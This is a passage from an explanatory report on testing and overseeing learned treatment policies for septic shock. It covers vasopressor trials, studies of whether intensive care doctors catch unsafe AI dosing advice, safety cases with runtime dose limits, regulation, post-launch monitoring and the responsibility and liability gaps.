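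Neither strategy closely resembles the learned rule, which has no fixed threshold. The rule's median of 0.20 lies between the two strategies' thresholds, but depending on the patient's condition, it would start vasopressin at or below 0.08 in a quarter of cases and at or above 0.45 in another quarter. If the lower threshold saves lives, that result will support starting earlier and perhaps make a simple rule more attractive than a learned one. If the two strategies do equally well, the learned rule could still be right about which patients benefit.

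The trial could also miss a benefit as large as the one in OVISS. The investigators planned for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%, or 5.4 percentage points. They expected only about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold, so the drop among those patients would have to be nearly 8 points, while OVISS's odds ratio implies a drop of about 5 points.

BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting, with 2,050 participants. It gives completion dates of 31 July 2026 for the main outcome and December 2027 for the whole study. The investigators do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026.

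Testing the OVISS rule itself would take another trial. According to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*, researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. A trial that randomized individual patients would need roughly 2,900 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. It should include both a usual-care group and a group treated by a simple early threshold, to show whether learning improves on the simpler rule.

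### Measuring what the reward leaves out

If a trial measures only what the reward measured, it can miss the same harms. For example, a trial of the OVISS rule might report only blood pressure, lactate, organ failure scores and noradrenaline doses. If the rule improved all of them, the trial would count as a success even if the vasopressin cut off the blood supply to some patients' fingers or intestines.

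VASSPR has a better list of safety outcomes: heart attacks, loss of blood supply to the gut, fingers, toes, nose or ears, disturbed heart rhythm, cardiac arrest and very low blood sodium. None of these has its own term in the OVISS reward. Staff judge the safety outcomes without knowing which strategy a patient was assigned, which matters because doctors who expect a drug to cause harm may look harder for it. VASSPR also counts days without dialysis, but its main published list of outcomes has no measure of survivors' quality of life.

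A trial may fail to detect a harm even if the harm is listed in advance. If a policy doubled the rate of a serious complication from 2% to 4%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients for an 80% chance of finding the difference. If it doubled the rate from 0.5% to 1%, the trial would need more than 9,000. A trial designed around deaths can therefore easily miss a harm that matters greatly to patients, so hospitals would have to keep counting such harms after the trial ended.

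*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, calls for prospective tests with safety-focused outcomes before such tools guide treatment. The people who wrote the reward should probably not choose those outcomes alone, since they are likely to overlook the same things twice. VASSPR's investigators asked a council of patients and families to comment on their design. A trial of a learned policy should also store each recommendation next to the treatment the patient received. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a harm came from the policy's advice or from a doctor's decision to ignore it.

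### Advice that doctors think unwise

A learned policy could improve on current practice where it disagrees with doctors, but those are the cases in which they will be least willing to follow it. A trial that lets doctors overrule the policy freely may hardly test these disagreements.

Suppose the policy and the doctors agree about 70 of 100 patients, and following the policy for the other 30 would lower their risk of death by 10 percentage points. If doctors always followed it, there would be three fewer deaths. If they overruled it for 20 of the 30, there would be only one fewer, and a trial would need about nine times as many patients to detect the benefit. In Wang and colleagues' trial, doctors turned down about one recommendation in ten, presumably the ones that would have tested the policy hardest.

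Forcing doctors in a trial to follow the policy's recommendations would be worse. The rebuilt AI Clinician recommended a large dose of fluid for a bypass patient with signs of fluid in her lungs, and no trial should oblige a doctor to give it.

VASSPR largely avoids the problem, because both of its thresholds fall within the range of current practice and doctors can depart from either. Peltan and colleagues cited both facts among their reasons for considering the risk minimal. The ethics board waived individual consent, partly because doctors often have to start vasopressors within minutes. Such a waiver would be harder to justify for a learned policy, since its advice differs from patient to patient and some of it may fall outside what any doctor would do.

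One reasonable compromise is to randomise only decisions where independent clinicians would accept either option. Doctors could still overrule the policy, but would record their reason at the time, before anyone knew the patient's outcome. This protects patients and keeps most of the information, but it leaves the policy's most unusual recommendations untested, and these may include both its best and its most dangerous. Researchers could gradually extend the trial to these recommendations if the policy first performed well on smaller disagreements.

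## Human oversight, safety arguments and regulation

Regulators also rely on doctors being able to overrule a policy in ordinary use. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review a system's output before anyone acts on it. This recommendation faces the dilemma that Burton and colleagues see in advisory systems, where doctors gain little from the advice if they judge independently and provide no safeguard if they simply accept it.

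### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well doctors catch bad advice. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors took turns in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, then saw a recommendation on a screen and could change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

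Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers wrote all six themselves instead of using a real learned policy. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes those that doctors referred to a senior colleague, who would probably have rejected them. Doctors neither stopped nor referred about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

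This is a good result, but the conditions favoured the doctors. They all had to choose their own doses before seeing the advice, so the experiment gives little evidence about doctors who look at the screen first. They had no time pressure, and they knew nobody had tested the tool prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, a far higher share than any hospital would tolerate. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 8 unsafe ones and 287 safe ones. They would probably also check less carefully after seeing mostly safe advice.

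A doctor can also reject a recommendation and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. The doctor has moved only a fifth of the way to the recommendation, an influence of 0.2, and would stop the recommended dose from being given, but the patient still gets nearly twice the dose first intended. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, which would give a colleague a chance to correct the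 dose.

That protection depends on having a senior colleague available. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation that they had meant to stop.

The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study were less discriminating than those in Festor and colleagues' study, probably because the latter used extreme doses. Physicians seem fairly good at catching wildly wrong doses, which a simple software check could also catch, but less reliable with doses that are somewhat wrong.

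### Whether explanations help

Doctors might be better at telling safe dose recommendations from dangerous ones if they knew why a system made them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each. With each case, the doctor saw either no extra information, other doctors' doses, a computer recommendation, or a computer recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

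Doctors changed fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres per hour when they saw the recommendation alone, and by 85 when they also saw an explanation. They changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.05 with or without an explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. The study did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so it cannot show whether explanations help doctors reject a bad dose.

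*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on that question from the simulated ward, where 19 of the 38 doctors had their eye movements tracked. Their eyes settled on the recommendation screen 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each of the four explanations on the screen, the averages were 94 and 75. The researchers found no clear sign that doctors turned to the explanations to check unsafe advice, but they acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a difference. The average for each explanation was about 25% higher when the advice was unsafe, so the study doesn't rule out that doctors used the explanations more. These counts also don't show whether doctors learned anything from the explanations they looked at.

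Some doctors in the earlier study complained that the explanations were not physiologically plausible. This is hard to fix if a policy has learned a pattern that doctors do not know about. They may mistake an accurate explanation of the pattern for an error, and could be persuaded by a more familiar explanation even if it is false.

Checking also takes time. BMJ Future Health argues that clinicians already care for patients "at the limits of time and attention". The 19 doctors took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. At that rate, a doctor who reviewed hourly advice for ten patients would spend 54 minutes of every hour doing so. Much of the 5.4 minutes went on assessing the patient, which doctors have to do anyway, but not every hour for every patient.

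### How a safety case works

Because doctors will miss some bad advice, developers need other reasons to believe that a policy is safe. They can set these out in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from a University of York team, explains how to build one. The guidance is for systems that make decisions without direct human control, but it also covers those that share responsibility with a person.

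A safety argument starts with a broad claim, such as "this policy is safe enough for adults with septic shock in this unit". Developers break it into narrower claims until they reach ones that evidence can support directly. They might claim that they have found all the important hazards, that the system keeps the risk from each one low, and that no oversized dose change reaches a doctor. Test results could support the last claim. If the argument relies on something like a list of hazards, developers also have to give reasons to believe the list is complete.

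Developers first define the operating context, which covers what the system does, where, and for whom. A definition with too little detail can hide a danger. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" but forget that some sensors cannot detect glass. Similarly, the description "patients with sepsis" could hide the difference between patients doctors are trying to save and patients in comfort care.

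Next, developers look for hazardous scenarios, which combine what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision. For example, an insulin pump is monitoring a patient, the patient's blood sugar rises, and the pump keeps the same infusion rate. Developers compare the true state with the system's estimate of it. Better sensors would help if the pump failed to detect the rise, but not if it detected the rise correctly and still made the wrong decision.

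For each hazard, developers write safety requirements and, if necessary, define a *reduced operating domain*, a narrower set of conditions in which the system may operate when something goes wrong. For example, a pump that loses its connection to the patient's electronic record might have to keep its current rate until the connection returns or a clinician intervenes. Developers then design the system to meet these requirements, look for new hazards that the design creates, plan for use outside the intended context, and test the result.

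Hawkins and colleagues' method requires others to decide how safe is safe enough, and they use driverless cars to show how hard that decision is. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether such cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Hospitals would face a similar choice over whether to compare a sepsis policy with the average doctor or the best.

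### A sudden change in vasopressor dose

The AI Clinician's reward does not penalise abrupt dose changes, which can be hazardous. Suppose a policy gives hourly advice on noradrenaline, and a patient's blood pressure is normal only because they are receiving 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Based on the normal pressure, the policy recommends stopping the drug. If the doctor follows this advice, the patient's blood pressure could collapse within minutes.

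The table shows how a safety case might deal with this hazard. The numbers are invented and are not clinical advice.

| Part of the safety case | Entry for this hazard |
|---|---|
| Operating context | Adults with septic shock who receive noradrenaline through a pump connected to the system; no patients in comfort care |
| Hazardous scenario | The patient depends on a high dose, blood pressure is normal, and the policy recommends a sudden large reduction |
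| Safety requirement | When the policy proposes a change of more than 0.05 within an hour, the system shall withhold the proposal and tell the doctor why |
| Runtime limit | Separate software compares every proposed dose with the pump's current dose before anything appears on the screen |
| Evidence | Tests of the limit, replayed patient records, simulated faults, and shadow mode on the ward |
| Limit on use | No advice if the latest pump reading is more than five minutes old |

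A *runtime limit* is a check that runs while the system is in use. Its main advantage is simplicity. Engineers can't test a neural network on every possible patient, but they can thoroughly test a short program that compares two numbers by trying changes just below, exactly at and just above 0.05, as well as missing readings and doses in the wrong units.

Evidence about the policy itself is weaker. If shadow mode recorded no oversized proposals in 3,000 patient-hours, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one per 1,000 patient-hours, or about 88 a year in a unit that always has ten patients on the system. The uncertainty is greater if most of those hours came from a few stable patients. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep the limit even if it never triggers during testing.

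None of these tests shows that 0.05 is the right number. Past records of larger changes would be confounded, because doctors often make such changes when a patient is deteriorating. Clinicians would have to choose the number, record their reasons and revise it as evidence came in.

### Limits with gaps of their own

A hand-written limit is also a specification and can be incomplete. The limit in the table restricts each hourly change but not the total, so the policy could reduce the dose from 0.30 to zero in six steps of 0.05 without triggering it. The limit also covers only noradrenaline, so the policy could recommend a permitted increase while starting vasopressin, and the combined effect could be abrupt.

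The limit can also block good advice when a patient suddenly gets worse and needs it most. If blood pressure collapses and the right response is to raise noradrenaline from 0.10 to 0.30 at once, the system will withhold that recommendation. Developers could have it show the largest permitted dose instead, but a recommendation of 0.15 might persuade a doctor to give too little. They could also lift the limit when blood pressure is very low, but then a falsely low sensor reading could let through a large dose that the patient did not need.

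Even the word "current" can cause errors if the system's record of the dose is out of date. If the nurse has lowered the dose from 0.30 to 0.10 but the system still has the old figure, a recommendation of 0.30 looks like no change, although it would triple the dose. The five-minute rule in the table reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the nurse may have changed the dose two minutes ago.

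Developers can find such gaps by looking for cases where the limit permits harm or prevents good care, just as they would for a reward. Hawkins and colleagues recommend independent review and simulation, and expect developers to revise earlier steps as they learn more. But each new exception makes the limit harder to test, so at some point restricting the policy to stable patients is safer than adding another exception.

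### American and European rules

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption therefore depends on the kind of doctor who, in Burton and colleagues' dilemma, gains little from the advice. In guidance finalised in 2022, the FDA reasoned that clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review when a decision is urgent. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition is statutory and still applies. A learned policy for septic shock would probably count as a device.

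If a device continues to learn after the FDA reviews it, patients may get a different version from the one it reviewed. The agency allows manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and how the changes could affect risk. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan might cover retraining a sepsis policy on recent patients, but presumably not changing its reward from survival to quality of life, because that would change the policy's purpose.

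Regulatory clearance is weak evidence that a medical device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for evaluations of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Lunde found that 34 had a registered prospective trial and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Lunde partly blames approval routes that let a manufacturer rely on a device's similarity to an older product. The lack of outcome testing is less alarming for software that only measures something on a scan than for software that chooses a drug dose. The search may also have missed some evaluations.

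The EU's AI Act classes many medical systems as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and ignore its output or stop it. Hospitals that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

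These duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. Europe's medical device rules apply in the meantime. A hospital could formally meet the oversight duty by training its doctors and giving them a stop button, but the experiments suggest it should also measure how often they catch bad advice.

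### Watching a policy after launch

A policy can become unsafe even if its code stays the same, because patients, treatments and doctors' habits change. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI systems. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" is too strong, because researchers often publish before or soon after a launch, and a hospital may monitor a system without describing this in a paper. Even so, the lack of any reported arrangement in all 12 studies is a poor result for such a basic safeguard.

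It is also unclear what hospitals should monitor. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for research on which measurements should trigger action and how to check a system when outcomes arrive late. For example, a sepsis policy rewarded for survival at 90 days will have been giving advice about patients for three months before the first full results arrive.

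Measures that give faster results, such as how often doctors overrule the policy, can be ambiguous. If doctors overrule 30% of recommendations in the first month and 5% a year later, they may have learned that the advice is good or they may have stopped checking it. A hospital could find out which by giving doctors simulated cases with planted errors every few months. Retraining also becomes harder if doctors nearly always follow the policy, because the new records will contain few examples of any other treatment.

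Reports from staff are another source of evidence. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI. The network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI investigates each report, tells the person who sent it what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about serious risks. ECRI says that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient.

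ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted the correct outputs. Many of the tools were note-taking software or chatbots, which fail in different ways from a dosing policy.

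Voluntary reporting works best when people can see that something has gone wrong. A nurse will probably report a pump that delivers ten times the intended dose. But if a policy gives every patient slightly too much fluid, each dose will look reasonable, and some of the patients who die would have died anyway. If the policy raised mortality from 20% to 22%, about 20 more of every 1,000 patients would die, but doctors couldn't tell which deaths it had caused. Even a randomised comparison would need about 13,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospitals would have to pool their outcome data to have a good chance of noticing.

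### Harm without a malfunction

Suppose the policy recommends a reduction of 0.05, within the limit, and an experienced doctor agrees. The patient's blood pressure collapses and the patient dies. The software met its specification, the hospital followed the manufacturer's instructions, and many other doctors would have made the same decision, so it is hard to say who is to blame.

Burton and colleagues call this a *responsibility gap*. They argue that people deserve moral blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and understood, or should have understood, the likely result. The developers did not choose this patient's dose, and the doctor could not fully inspect how the policy arrived at it. The gap is narrower for an advisory system than for an autonomous one because a doctor makes the final decision, but the doctor may have had little real chance to spot the error.

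Developers who know that their reward ignores abrupt changes, and still release the policy without a limit on them, have enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. Burton and colleagues suggest that clinicians, engineers and lawyers work through difficult cases together during design, revising their judgements and principles until they are consistent. This gives developers more control over what the system does and leaves them with fewer excuses, but it does not help with harm that arises from changes after the design is finished.

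The law has a separate problem, which Burton and colleagues call the *liability gap*. In their account of English law as of 2019, a hospital must compensate a patient if its doctor negligently gives the wrong dose, even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. This rule does not apply if an autonomous system gives the same dose, because software is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. The patient must instead show that the hospital was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the system. A hospital could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a doctor with an autonomous system, which would make it harder for injured patients to get compensation.

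Suing the manufacturer might not help a patient. The patient could claim without proving carelessness, but only by showing that the product was defective, which is difficult if it met regulatory standards. This no-fault rule probably did not cover software delivered over the internet. The manufacturer could also argue that the defect appeared after the sale, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. An ordinary negligence claim avoids some of these obstacles but requires proof of fault, which is expensive when the flaw is in a learned policy.

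Burton and colleagues argue that the law should be neutral between people and technology, so that it does not reward hospitals for switching. The EU has since partly addressed the gap with a directive, adopted in 2024, that explicitly treats software as a product. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not apply in England.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) addresses what happens before a case reaches court. It describes an "accountability vacuum", in which laws exist but nobody has clearly taken on the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a system. Agyei proposes going beyond current legal duties by assigning these tasks for the system's whole life, along with responsibility for investigating incidents and for telling patients what happened and how to seek redress. For the vasopressor policy, the hospital would have to name who chose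 the limit of 0.05, who reviews the recommendations it blocks, and who can switch the system off overnight.
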